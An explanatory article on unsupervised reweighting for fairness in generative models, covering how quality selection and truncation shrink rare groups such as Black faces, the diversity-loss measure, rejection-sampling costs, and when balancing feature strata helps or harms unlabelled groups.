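# Unsupervised reweighting for fairness in generative models, and the generation settings it fits

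## What problem does unsupervised reweighting address?

Unsupervised reweighting changes how often a generative model produces different kinds of output, without using labels for the kinds that matter. A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, and produces new ones by sampling at random from the distribution it has learned. Some share of its faces will therefore be old, some bearded and some Black, even if nobody chose those shares. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would reproduce the shares found there.

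Generative models often fail to match the distribution of their training data, and they tend to underproduce what is rare in it. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a "mode" is a common kind of output around which the distribution concentrates. They first noticed it in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In severe cases, a GAN produces near-copies of a few images. Unsupervised reweighting addresses a milder form, in which classes already rare in the training data become rarer still in the output. *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for faces. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies the term to language models and argues that when only the dominant modes survive, the modes of minoritized populations disappear.

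Zameshina and colleagues proposed unsupervised reweighting as a remedy. A target group (their term is "target class") is a set of outputs whose frequency matters but for which the method uses no labels. Faces of one ethnicity are the standard example.

### Selecting for quality

Their example is StyleGAN2, a GAN that was one of the best face generators of its day. An automatic ethnicity classifier labelled 71.55% of its faces white and 4.64% Black. With EvolGAN, a method for getting better-looking images out of an existing GAN, the white share rose to 81.25% and the Black share fell to 0%.

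*EvolGAN* (Roziere, Teytaud and colleagues, 2020) looks for better images from a GAN without retraining anything. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image, and normally one draws the numbers once and keeps the result. EvolGAN instead searches for a latent vector whose image gets a high score from Koncept512, a network that predicts how people would rate an image's technical quality. The "budget" is the number of images the generator makes in one search. In the simplest version, random search, a budget of 40 (the one behind the 0% figure) means making 40 faces and returning the one with the top score. Human raters preferred the EvolGAN image about 84% of the time for cats, but only about 60% of the time for faces, which StyleGAN2 already did well.

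The 0% figure is hard to judge because Zameshina and colleagues give no sample size for it. The 81.25% figure is exactly 13 in 16, so the sample may have been as small as 16 faces, though a larger sample could also produce that percentage. A group with a true share of 4.64% would be missing from a sample of 16 faces nearly half the time by chance, but from a sample of 80 only about 2% of the time. The loss was smaller in a supplementary test in the same paper, where the Black share fell from 4.80% to 2.97% when EvolGAN selected 100 of 1,979 StyleGAN2 faces.

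Independent evidence supports the direction, though, and helps show where the loss occurs. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, had people label 1,000 images from FFHQ, a standard training collection for face GANs, and found 69% white and 4% Black faces. A model closely related to StyleGAN2 kept those proportions when trained on FFHQ. They then tested truncation, a common setting that pulls every latent vector towards the average one and yields cleaner faces. Strong truncation reduced the Black share from 4% to 0%. So for this family of models, truncation seems to have caused most of the loss, and the base generator little of it.

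Searching for sharper images can change which groups appear in them, because quality scores are correlated with group. Zameshina and colleagues divided StyleGAN2 faces into four ethnic classes and computed the rank correlation between quality scores and how strongly the classifier assigned a face to each class. For the largest class, the correlation was 0.16 with Koncept512 and 0.22 with AVA, a scorer of aesthetic quality. For the other three, it was between −0.11 and 0.06. These correlations are weak and do not simply rise with class size, since the smallest class had the second-highest. The largest class here has 52.2% of the faces, which does not match the 71.55% that Zameshina and colleagues report elsewhere for the same generator.

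Even a weak correlation between group and score can do a lot of harm when a search picks the highest-scoring faces. Suppose scores follow a bell curve of the same width in every group, and a group with 4.64% of the faces averages half a standard deviation below the rest. If the search returns one face at random, the group's share stays at 4.64%. If it returns the best of 10, the share falls to about 2%, and with the best of 40 it falls to about 1.5%, because the winner comes from the far upper tail, where a lower average reduces the group's share most.

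Zameshina and colleagues attribute the correlation to class size, because the generator produces its best images for the most frequent class, and those images score higher. But the largest class is presumably also white faces, and a scorer might give them higher scores because they are white. Maluleke and colleagues have evidence for both explanations. They trained one generator on faces that were 80% Black and another on faces that were 80% white, and truncation pushed each towards its own majority, which looks like an effect of class size. But their annotators also rated white faces as higher quality than Black ones in both real photographs and generated images, which class size cannot explain.

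More recent systems use different scorers but have a similar problem. Many image pipelines now rely on reward models, which are networks that estimate how good an image is and are often trained on people's preferences between images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the random input of three image generators to raise the reward score, using prompts that did not mention race. Of the images that started with a non-White subject, 76.1% ended with a White one under the reward model ImageReward and 89.2% under another called HPS. They add that picking the highest-scoring of several images applies the same skewed filter. EvolGAN's random search selects images this way.

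*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) gives reason not to read every such result as a preference for light skin. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real face photographs. Two of the four scorers tested gave lower scores to photographs changed in either direction, and one of them had strongly preferred darker skin on synthetic faces but did not on the real ones. This does not contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues because, as Xu stresses, skin lightness is only one part of perceived race. Xu also notes that a preference for unaltered images indirectly favours common appearances over rare ones.

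The shift can also happen without a scorer. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines guidance, the setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. On the model FLUX.2, increasing guidance enlarged the majority gender's share for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that sampling settings can reduce bias as well as amplify it in an already trained diffusion model.

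### Diversity loss

Zameshina and colleagues measure the damage with a single number. Give each group *i* a target frequency *f*ᵢ, the share it ought to have, and let *f*′ᵢ be the share it actually gets. The diversity loss is

$$\Delta = 1 - \min_{i:\,f_i>0}\frac{f'_i}{f_i}$$

It is 0 when every group hits its target and 1 when some group is missing from the output. The targets come from the training data, or from the original generator when the aim is to measure how EvolGAN changed it. The formula doesn't ensure that these targets are fair, and other targets can be used instead.

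If three groups have target shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, and a model delivers 78%, 20% and 2%, the ratios of actual to target share are 1.11, 0.80 and 0.40. Δ is one minus the smallest ratio, or 0.60, which means the worst-served group has lost 60% of its intended share. If the middle group then falls from 20% to 12% and the largest rises to 86%, the ratios become 1.23, 0.48 and 0.40. Δ is still 0.60, although the middle group has lost over half its intended share, because Δ measures only the worst-served group. With the middle group still at 20%, raising the smallest group from 2% to 3% would have cut Δ to 0.40.

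By this measure, the loss grows with EvolGAN's budget. For faces in the bottom fifth of AVA aesthetic scores, the Δ between EvolGAN with random search and PGAN, the older GAN it was improving, was 0.675 at a budget of 10, 0.785 at 20 and 0.876 at 40. Some of this loss is expected, because quality selection is meant to remove low-scoring faces. With a local search, which changes the latent vector a little at a time, Δ was much lower, at 0.108, 0.204 and 0.333. Some loss can also come from the base model. Before any selection, PGAN had a Δ of a little over 0.3 across the four ethnic classes when measured against its training data.

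Roziere and colleagues reported that local search preserves diversity, which they measured as the average visual difference between random pairs of images. On a set of fashion photographs, this average barely changed (0.306 before local search, 0.303 after). But small groups have little effect on such an average. If a group makes up 4.64% of the images, fewer than one pair in ten contains a member of it, so the whole group could disappear without changing the average much.

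### Why the labels may be missing

When the target groups are labeled, a designer can correct an imbalance by counting each group, comparing it with its target, and returning more outputs from the groups that fall short. Zameshina and colleagues want a method for designers who cannot do this, mostly because they do not yet know which groups to count. The researchers argue that people rarely set out to build an unfair system, and that sensitive attributes tend to come as a surprise.

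The 2022 paper's example is a soap dispenser whose designers had not imagined that it might fail on black skin. Mic's *The Reason This "Racist Soap Dispenser" Doesn't Work on Black Skin* reports that at a hotel in Atlanta a Black guest, T.J. Fitzpatrick, could get no soap from any of about ten dispensers, while a white friend could. The sensor emits near-infrared light and detects a hand when the light reflects off it, so a surface that absorbs the light will not trigger it. The example is weaker than the 2022 paper suggests, because Richard Whitney, the vice-president of product at Particle, who explains the sensor in the article, doubted that skin colour was the cause, given how little the palms in the video differed in shade.

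Besides ethnicity and gender, Zameshina and colleagues list attributes that a designer could easily overlook: aesthetics, body mass index, social origin, geographical origin, and even camera quality. Facial attractiveness is a good recent example, since few teams building an image generator in 2022 would have thought to count how many plain faces it produced. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces for image quality or for aesthetic preference. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even among real photographs. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of five preference models.

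People can also disagree about labels. Maluleke and colleagues treat race as an observer's perception rather than a fact about the picture, and their annotators agreed with an existing dataset's labels on only 76% of faces.

Another approach is to search for the missing attributes. *RAIGen* (2026) describes a method that identifies rare attributes in a text-to-image model, names them and adds them to the prompt, so that the model generates them more often. This helps only with the attributes the search finds. A method that doesn't need attributes to be named could in principle help with the rest.

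Unsupervised reweighting corrects a model without labels, but checking whether a target group has recovered still requires them. The 2022 ethnicity figures above rely on a single automatic classifier. If that classifier mistook 2% of the other faces for Black ones, the error would add 1.9 percentage points to a share reported as 4.64%. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that measured shares depend on prompts, sampling settings and labelling tools. Even changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt, they report, shifts the demographics of the results.

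### Three settings

Unsupervised reweighting sorts a generator's outputs into cells, called strata, using features from other trained networks. It then discards some outputs from over-full strata, in the hope that the unlabelled target groups will also move towards their targets. Whether this makes sense depends on how people use the generator. Zameshina and colleagues distinguish three settings. A "context" here is whatever input comes with a request, such as a low-resolution photograph to sharpen.

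| Setting | What happens at each request | Frequencies to match | Does reweighting fit, according to Zameshina and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context, one output | The model returns one image | The target frequencies, for example those of the training data | Yes |
| Context, one output | The user supplies a context and the model returns one image | Those of the contexts, for example the ethnic mix of the people in the low-resolution photographs | Yes |
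| Context, several outputs | The user supplies a context, the model returns several images, and the user keeps one | Those the contexts lead one to expect | No; they propose generating several varied images instead |

The problem with generating a single output from a context became notorious in 2020, when a tool for sharpening pixelated portraits turned Barack Obama into a white man. Such a tool gives the user one face, with no choice of which. When a tool offers several outputs, the user can choose among them, so the group frequencies among the images people keep depend on their choices as well as on the model. Zameshina and colleagues assign only multiple generation to this setting, but elsewhere in the same paper they say it can be combined with reweighting.

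## How does reweighting by rejection work, and where do the strata come from?

Unsupervised reweighting discards outputs from over-full strata using a small program placed between the generator and the user. The program works out which stratum each output belongs to, then either passes the output on or discards it and runs the generator again. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The program needs only repeated outputs from the generator, so Zameshina and colleagues present it as a drop-in improvement for any generative model, with no retraining.

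### The rejection rule

Suppose for now that someone has already divided all possible outputs into strata that do not overlap. Let *p*ᵢ be the target frequency of stratum *i*, and *p*′ᵢ the frequency with which the generator actually produces it. Algorithm 1 in the 2022 paper then has four steps:

1. Draw a new output from the generator, independently of all earlier draws.
2. Find the stratum *i* that contains it.
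3. Keep the output with the probability *a*ᵢ given below. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.
4. Return the output.

$$a_i=\frac{p_i/p'_i}{\max_j\,(p_j/p'_j)}$$

The ratio *p*ᵢ/*p*′ᵢ is the factor by which a stratum's share must be multiplied. It is above 1 for a stratum that the generator underproduces and below 1 for one that it overproduces. Because some ratios exceed 1, they cannot serve as probabilities, so the algorithm divides them all by the largest. The most underproduced stratum therefore has a keep probability of 1. Rejection cannot make more of a rare kind of output, so it can raise that kind's share only by discarding other outputs.

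The proof that this yields the target frequencies takes a few lines. Write *R* for the largest ratio, max(*p*ⱼ/*p*′ⱼ). A single draw lands in stratum *i* with probability *p*′ᵢ, and the algorithm then keeps it with probability (*p*ᵢ/*p*′ᵢ)/*R*. The probability that both happen is

$$p'_i\cdot\frac{p_i/p'_i}{R}=\frac{p_i}{R}$$

A draw lies in stratum *i* and is kept with probability *p*ᵢ/*R*. The target frequencies *p*ᵢ sum to 1, so adding this up over all strata gives 1/*R*, the probability that the algorithm keeps a given draw. A kept draw therefore lies in stratum *i* with probability (*p*ᵢ/*R*) ÷ (1/*R*) = *p*ᵢ. Draws are independent, so earlier rejections don't change this probability, and the returned outputs have exactly the target frequencies.

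The same calculation gives the expected number of draws per returned output. Each draw succeeds with probability 1/*R*, so the number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean *R*. This mean is at least 1, because the target and model frequencies each sum to 1, so the targets cannot all be below the corresponding model frequencies. It equals 1 only when the generator already meets every target.

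Here is an example with three strata, in which the generator badly underproduces C.

| Stratum | Target *p* | Model *p*′ | Ratio *p*/*p*′ | Keep probability | Expected in 1,000 draws | Expected to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.179 | 700 | 125 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 250 | 75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The algorithm keeps 250 of 1,000 draws, split 50%, 30% and 20% as intended, so each returned output takes four draws on average. The generator slightly underproduces B, but the algorithm still discards 70% of B outputs because the shortfall in C is much larger. Each draw has a 75% chance of rejection, so about one request in a hundred needs more than 16 draws.

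Rejection does not change the makeup of a stratum, because every output in it has the same chance of being kept. If 3% of the faces in a stratum were Black before the correction, 3% are Black afterwards. How much a target group gains therefore depends on how it is spread across the strata, and balancing the strata does not by itself ensure that the group gains.

Rejection sampling can work without strata. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi et al., 2023) gives the general rule, which keeps each output with probability proportional to the ratio of its density under the target distribution to its density under the model. For photographs, nobody knows either density. One method estimates the ratio with a GAN's discriminator, the network that learned to tell real images from generated ones. But photographs have so many dimensions that the largest ratio over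 all possible images can be so high that the sampler rejects nearly everything. Strata make the problem manageable by replacing the ratio for each image with a ratio for each cell, which one can estimate by counting. However, this corrects only each cell's share of the output.

### What rejection costs

The cost is closely tied to the diversity loss Δ, which was one minus the smallest ratio of actual to target frequency. If one computes Δ over the strata instead of over the target groups, the smallest value of *p*′/*p* is 1 − Δ, and the largest value of *p*/*p*′ is its reciprocal. So

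$$R=\frac{1}{1-\Delta}$$

In the example, Δ is 0.75, so each accepted sample takes four draws on average. It would take two draws at a Δ of 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The number of draws depends only on the worst-served stratum.

The extra draws multiply the work the generator already does for each output. EvolGAN with random search and a budget of 40 had a Δ of 0.876 for faces in the bottom fifth of aesthetic scores. If a designer used that group as a stratum and required its full original share, the correction would take about eight draws per returned face. Each draw is a search through 40 images, so one face would need over 320 images. Zameshina and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting adds computation but do not report how many draws their corrections took.

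In *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author as the 2023 work on budgets, language models wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of people they chose themselves. Women made up about 25% of the real biographies used for comparison, but only about 16% of the generated ones in the worst case. The paper estimates that getting equal numbers of men and women may require generating "more than 5×" as many samples, but that figure looks too high.

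The formula gives a much lower figure. With targets of 0.5 and 0.5 and model frequencies of 0.84 and 0.16, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.16, or about 3.1. Counting draws gives the same result, since a hundred biographies with equal shares need 50 about women, and at 16% it takes about 313 draws to find them. Vérine and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their figure. It may come from the ratio of men to women in the output, 0.84/0.16, which is 5.25, or from the 6.25 draws it takes on average to find one biography of a woman, although only half of the returned biographies have to be about women.

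If the target is only the 25% share in the real biographies, the largest ratio is 0.25/0.16, and the expected number of draws falls to about 1.6. The choice of target can thus affect the number of draws as much as the generator's bias does. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives the number of draws as the reason for using rejection only on images, but the main text also describes using it to match the gender shares of biographies, so it is unclear whether rejection was run on text.

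For biographies, the same researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that specified the person's gender. This is more efficient because it lets a designer set the proportions without discarding anything. It works when the designer knows the group and the model can take an instruction about it. Unsupervised reweighting is for cases where the designer doesn't know the group.

### Missing and miscounted strata

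If the generator never produces some stratum that has a positive target, *p*′ᵢ is 0 and the ratio is infinite. The keep probability of every other stratum is then zero, so the loop rejects every output and runs forever. Zameshina and colleagues exclude this case by assuming in Algorithm 1 that every stratum has a non-zero probability under the original generator.

This restriction matters for the example that motivates the method. In the supplementary test where EvolGAN reduced the Black share from 4.80% to 2.97%, a designer with labels could restore the original share with about 1.6 draws per face, provided no other group had fallen further. If the share were truly 0%, as in the headline figure for a budget of 40, no number of draws would restore it. When the groups are unlabelled, the failure can go unnoticed, because a target group may have vanished while every stratum still has plenty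 of members. The algorithm then runs normally and returns none of that group.

Rejection takes many draws when a stratum has almost vanished from the generator's output. If the generator in the example produced C once in 1,000 draws instead of once in 20, the largest ratio would be 200, and each accepted sample would take 200 draws on average, which is too many for most applications.

The 2023 paper by Verine and colleagues gives the best rule for a fixed budget. Let *K* be the average number of draws per output that a designer can afford, with *K* smaller than *R*. The rule scales all the ratios up by a common factor and caps any keep probability that would exceed 1:

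$$a_i=\min\!\left(\frac{p_i}{p'_i}\cdot\frac{c_K}{R},\;1\right)$$

The designer chooses the constant *c*_K, which is at least 1, so that the algorithm keeps one draw in *K* on average. The researchers proved that, for a finite set of possible outputs, no other rule with the same budget brings the delivered distribution closer to the target. This holds for all *f*-divergences, a broad family of distance measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result also applies to strata because there are finitely many of them.

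With a budget of two draws in the example, the keep probabilities become 0.40 for A, 0.675 for B and 1 for C. The delivered shares are then 56.25%, 33.75% and 10%. A and B keep their intended ratio of five to three, and C doubles from 5% to 10%, which is half its target of 20%. C cannot go higher because a budget of *K* draws can multiply a stratum's share by at most *K*, even if the algorithm keeps every output from that stratum. The diversity loss over the strata therefore goes from Δ to 1 − *K*(1 − Δ), here from 0.75 to 0.5. With a budget of four, a stratum at 0.1% would reach at most 0.4%, and a stratum at zero would stay there.

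The example so far has used exact frequencies, but in practice the designer has to estimate them by counting outputs, and errors in the counts distort the delivered shares. Suppose the designer estimates the model frequencies from 200 outputs. About 10 of them should fall in C, but a count of 7 or 13 would not be unusual. If the count is 7, the designer estimates C's share at 3.5% and corrects too strongly, so C makes up about 27% of the delivered outputs instead of 20%. If the count is 13, C makes up about 16%. With 20,000 outputs, an equally typical error would leave C within about half a percentage point of its target.

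A stratum with *n* counted members usually has a relative error of about 1/√*n*, so it takes a hundred members to get within about 10%. Target frequencies have the same kind of error if they also come from a sample. A small sample can also miss a stratum. A stratum with a true share of 0.5% would be absent from a sample of 200 more than a third of the time, and the algorithm would then stall on it even though the generator can produce it. Zameshina and colleagues say that they used statistics from large datasets and that precision might be an issue with small ones. The sample size needed depends on the number of strata, which can grow very quickly.

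### Building strata without group labels

If a designer knew the target groups and had a classifier for them, those groups could serve as strata, and rejection would restore their shares exactly. The unsupervised version has to divide the outputs another way, so Zameshina and colleagues use networks that others trained for different purposes. Such a network computes numbers called features from each face, and faces with similar features go into the same stratum.

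For faces, they used several kinds of features. An emotion classifier sorts expressions into seven classes, and the layer just before its output holds 100 numbers that describe a face in more detail than the class does. VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, supplied 128 features, each reduced to 0 or 1. They also list the quality score from Koncept512, the same scorer that EvolGAN uses for selection, and the four numbers that determine an ethnicity classifier's output.

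To turn these features into strata, one chooses *d* of them and divides the range of each into *M* equally frequent bins. With *M* = 3, the bins of a quality score are its low, middle and high thirds. A stratum is one combination of bins, such as "low third on feature 12, high third on feature 40". Two features with three bins each give nine strata.

Strata can differ in size even when each feature is split into equal bins. If two features rise and fall together, most faces in the low third on one are also in the low third on the other, and mixed combinations are rare. If the two features always agree, only three of the nine cells contain any faces. Correlated features therefore leave many cells with few faces, where the estimates are worst.

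The designer gets the target frequencies by running the same networks over a collection of images whose make-up they want to reproduce, such as the training data. They need to have these images, but the images don't need labels. It is hard to set the targets any other way, because someone who knows the groups can decide that half the biographies should be about women, but has no similar basis for deciding what share of faces should be in the top third of feature 40. The natural option is therefore to copy the frequencies of some collection, including its imbalances. The same difficulty arises in diffusion models. *Debias Anything* (2026) describes a method that is given no attribute, so its users can set targets only over the clusters it finds.

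There are *M*ᵈ strata. The table lists several settings from the 2022 experiments and, for each, the average number of images a stratum would contain out of a million.

| Features *d* | Bins *M* | Possible strata | Images per stratum, from a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | about 12,300 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | about 17 |
| 80 | 2 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | practically none |
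| 80 | 8 | about 1.8 × 10⁷² | practically none |

Even 81 strata need a fair amount of data. Suppose the generator already matches the target, and all 81 strata have equal shares. A designer who knows the targets exactly but estimates the model frequencies from 1,000 outputs would expect about 12 outputs per stratum. By chance, the emptiest stratum would typically contain only 4 or 5. Its ratio would be roughly 2.5 to 3, and the algorithm would discard more than half of all draws to correct an imbalance that does not exist. The share of draws discarded depends on the largest ratio, and with many strata that ratio tends to belong to whichever stratum was most undercounted by chance.

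Ten features in three bins each, the setting that scored best in the hardest test, would need nearly six million images to average 100 per stratum. The paper also reports results for 80 features in 8 bins each, but does not explain how it handled so many strata. Algorithm 1 as printed could not have used all of them, because almost every image in any possible dataset would be alone in its stratum. Almost every new draw would land in a stratum with no count for either the model or the target, and the algorithm has no rule for that case.

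There are ways around this, but each changes the method. A designer could merge thin cells, group the faces into a modest number of clusters, or balance the features separately instead of using joint cells. Survey statisticians often take the last approach when they weight a sample to match a census. They correct for age, then for region, and repeat until both sets of totals settle, because correcting one variable disturbs any other that is correlated with it. Zameshina and colleagues propose correcting first for the sensitive attributes a designer knows, then for generic strata as a safeguard for the rest. A single pass in that order could move the known attributes away from their targets again. Using the known attributes and the generic features together as joint strata would avoid this but create even more cells.

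They generally advise using as many variables as possible, as long as there is enough data to estimate the statistics precisely. In practice, the amount of data limits the number of variables. In the supplementary test they used only four binary features from VGG-Face, which give 16 strata. The test had 1,979 faces, or about 124 per stratum on average, enough for a typical error of roughly 9%.

### How unsupervised is it?

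All of these features depended on labels. *Deep Face Recognition*, the paper by Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman behind VGG-Face, describes a collection of 2.6 million images of more than 2,600 people, labelled by identity through a mix of automation and human work. An emotion classifier likewise learns from faces with labelled expressions, and Koncept512 predicts how people would rate an image. The correction is therefore unsupervised only with respect to the target groups, and it relies heavily on labels that other people collected for other reasons.

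A face-recognition network mostly suits the method. It is trained to tell thousands of people apart, so it is likely to pick up on skin tone, sex, age and face shape. Its features may then carry much of the information in an ethnicity label without anyone having to supply one. The method would probably do badly with camera quality, which Zameshina and colleagues list among the attributes that designers overlook. Camera quality does not help to identify anyone, so a good face-recognition network should learn to ignore it. Choosing a feature network therefore means guessing which attributes might matter, though the guess is much looser than a list of groups.

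It can also be hard to establish whether a feature is independent of the target. The 2022 paper treats the emotion features as unrelated to ethnicity, but it also states that the emotion and ethnicity classifiers both use VGG-Face, and it cites a single public code project for the two. *Face expression and ethnic recognition*, which describes what appears to be a copy of that project, reports that both models were trained on the same 580 photographs of 32 people, each showing several expressions. It also describes an emotion model that uses 102 measurements of the position of the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, without VGG-Face. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is uncertain exactly which features defined the strata in that test. If both classifiers did build on VGG-Face, the emotion features may have contained traces of ethnicity.

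The small training set also affects the scoring. The project reports 95% accuracy for the ethnicity classifier on photographs held back from training. With only 32 people and several pictures of each, holding back photographs at random would leave other pictures of nearly everyone in the training set. The classifier could do well by recognising individuals, and its accuracy on strangers, let alone on generated faces, might be considerably lower. The 2022 paper relies on this classifier for most of its ethnicity figures, though human raters labelled the faces in two tests.

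The experiments vary in how unsupervised they are. When the target was faces with low aesthetic scores, Zameshina and colleagues built strata from the ethnicity classifier, which uses ethnicity labels but is unsupervised with respect to aesthetics. When the targets were ethnic groups, they built strata from the emotion features. In another test, they used the ethnicity classifier's outputs as strata to restore ethnic groups, which they present as the easy case because the variables are related. Half of the supplementary test is only partly unsupervised, because it uses the VGG-Face features that correlate most with the target group, and identifying them requires labels for the group. The other half picks features at random and needs no such labels.

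Later work has tended to describe only the easy case. In their 2026 paper on biographies, Vérine and colleagues describe the 2022 method as rejection sampling on predicted sensitive attributes, and note that it requires a classifier for them. Such a classifier is easy to build for the biographies, since counting "he" and "she" in the text is usually enough. When a classifier is available, it is worth using, because strata that match the target groups restore their shares exactly and keep the number of cells small.

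## When does balancing the strata help a group nobody labelled?

Unless the strata match a target group, balancing them may raise the group's share, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the group is distributed across the strata.

### Splitting the shortfall

Let C be a target group, such as Black faces. As before, *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the target and model frequencies of stratum *j*, with the targets here taken from the training data. Let *q*ⱼ be the share of C within the stratum in the data, and *q*′ⱼ its share within the stratum in the model's output. If a stratum should hold half of all faces and 10% of those are Black, it contributes 5 percentage points to the Black share. Adding up these contributions gives C's overall share, and the gap between data and model splits into two parts:

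$$\sum_j p_jq_j-\sum_j p'_jq'_j=\underbrace{\sum_j (p_j-p'_j)\,q'_j}_{\text{between strata}}+\underbrace{\sum_j p_j\,(q_j-q'_j)}_{\text{within strata}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the sum of *p*ⱼ*q*′ⱼ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

The between-strata part arises because the model produces the strata in the wrong proportions, and the within-strata part arises because C has the wrong share inside them. Rejection moves every *p*′ⱼ to *p*ⱼ but leaves *q*′ⱼ unchanged, so C's new share is the sum of *p*ⱼ*q*′ⱼ. This removes the between-strata part and leaves all of the within-strata part.

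Social scientists know this split as the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives in the same form. They use it, for example, to separate the part of a wage gap due to differences in schooling from the part due to different pay for the same schooling. The split isn't unique, because one could equally multiply the differences in stratum frequency by the data's shares *q*ⱼ. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse the conclusion. For reweighting, the model's shares are the right ones, because every image that rejection returns comes from the model.

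### Help, harm and no effect

Suppose two strata should each make up half the output, but the model produces them at 70% and 30%. The table shows three ways C could be spread across them.

| Case | C's share of strata 1 and 2, data | C's share of strata 1 and 2, model | C overall, data | C overall, model | C after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10%, 20% | 6%, 16% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
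| Harm | 20%, 10% | 16%, 6% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| No effect | 15%, 15% | 11%, 11% | 15% | 11% | 11% |

C's share before reweighting differs across the three cases. In all of them, C is 4 percentage points too rare inside every stratum, so reweighting always leaves it 4 points short, at 11%.

Reweighting helps C when C is more common in stratum 2, which the model underproduces. That underproduction adds another 2 points to C's shortfall, and reweighting removes them. Reweighting harms C when C is more common in stratum 1, which the model overproduces. The surplus had offset part of C's loss within the strata, so removing it doubles C's shortfall from 2 points to 4. If C is equally common in both strata, changing their proportions has no effect on it. The correction takes about 1.7 draws per returned output in every case, even when C doesn't benefit.

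With many strata it is easier to think in terms of a covariance. Let *w*ⱼ be the ratio *p*ⱼ/*p*′ⱼ, and let *q̄*′ be C's overall share in the model's output. The change in C's share is then

$$\sum_j (p_j-p'_j)\,q'_j=\sum_j p'_j\,(w_j-1)(q'_j-\bar q')$$

C gains only if it tends to be more common than average in the strata that the model underproduces. So balancing strata that are "unrelated" to a group can help the group only if they are in fact statistically associated with it in this direction. Any gain beyond chance for ethnic groups from Zameshina and colleagues' emotion features must come from an association between those features and ethnicity.

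The association also has to exist in the model's output. Suppose C makes up 10% of one stratum and 20% of the other in the training photographs, but 11% of both in the model's output. A designer going by the photographs would expect balancing the strata to raise C's share by 2 points, but it would stay at 11%.

If the model gets the contents of each stratum right, so that *q*′ⱼ equals *q*ⱼ, the within-strata part is zero and balancing the strata restores every group's share, including groups nobody has thought of. This is the best reason for using many features, since the model and the data may differ less within finer strata. But the number of images needed to count the strata grows just as quickly as before.

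### Is harm unlikely?

Zameshina and colleagues argue that reweighting is "rarely detrimental". It increases the diversity loss for C, they point out, only if two conditions hold together:

- C is too rare within the strata, on average over the target frequencies. In symbols, Σ *p*ⱼ(*q*ⱼ − *q*′ⱼ) > 0.
- C loses share when the strata are balanced. In symbols, Σ *q*′ⱼ(*p*′ⱼ − *p*ⱼ) > 0.

They grant that C may well be too rare within the strata, since they care about exactly the case where a model does badly on C. But they think balancing is unlikely to reduce C's share, because that would conflict with the general observation that models lose diversity mostly in rare classes.

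The expectation is reasonable, but the argument depends on treating a rare group as if it must sit in rare strata. Balancing the strata reduces C's share when the model overproduces the strata in which C is relatively common, whether or not those strata are rare. If a rare group sits mainly in rare strata, mode collapse shrinks those strata, and restoring them brings the group back. But a rare group can also sit mainly in a common stratum.

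Balancing the strata can make an unlabelled group rarer, as an invented example with nose studs shows. The strata are people under 60 and people of 60 or over. Older people make up 20% of the data but only 10% of the model's output. In the data, 5% of younger faces and 1% of older ones have a nose stud, and in the output 4% and 0.8% do. As the argument assumes, older faces and nose studs are both rarer in the output than in the data, with nose studs falling from 4.2% to 3.68% of all faces. Yet restoring older faces to 20% of the output cuts nose studs further, to 3.36%, because it replaces younger faces with older ones, which have nose studs less often.

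The diversity loss could hide this. If a designer computes Δ over older faces and nose studs together, it improves from 0.5 to 0.2, because older people were the worst-served group before the correction. When groups don't overlap and together cover all outputs, their shares sum to 100%, so any correction that raises one group's share lowers another's. The hope is that reweighting lowers the shares of groups that were overrepresented.

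Zameshina and colleagues use equally frequent bins, which weakens the argument further. With a single feature, no stratum is meant to be rarer than any other, so a tendency to lose rare classes doesn't help predict which strata the model will underproduce. Rare strata appear only when several features are combined.

Equal bins also tend to put the cuts where images are dense, which makes the counts sensitive to small differences between real and generated images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, proved that when a model shifts every image's score slightly, the change in the share above a cut-off depends on how many images lie near it. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve and generated faces score a tenth of a standard deviation too high. The share above the median rises from 50% to 54%, but the share above a cut two standard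 deviations out rises only from 2.3% to 2.9%. Such a shift might come only from slightly smoother skin, but reweighting would still correct for it, and that could help or hurt C.

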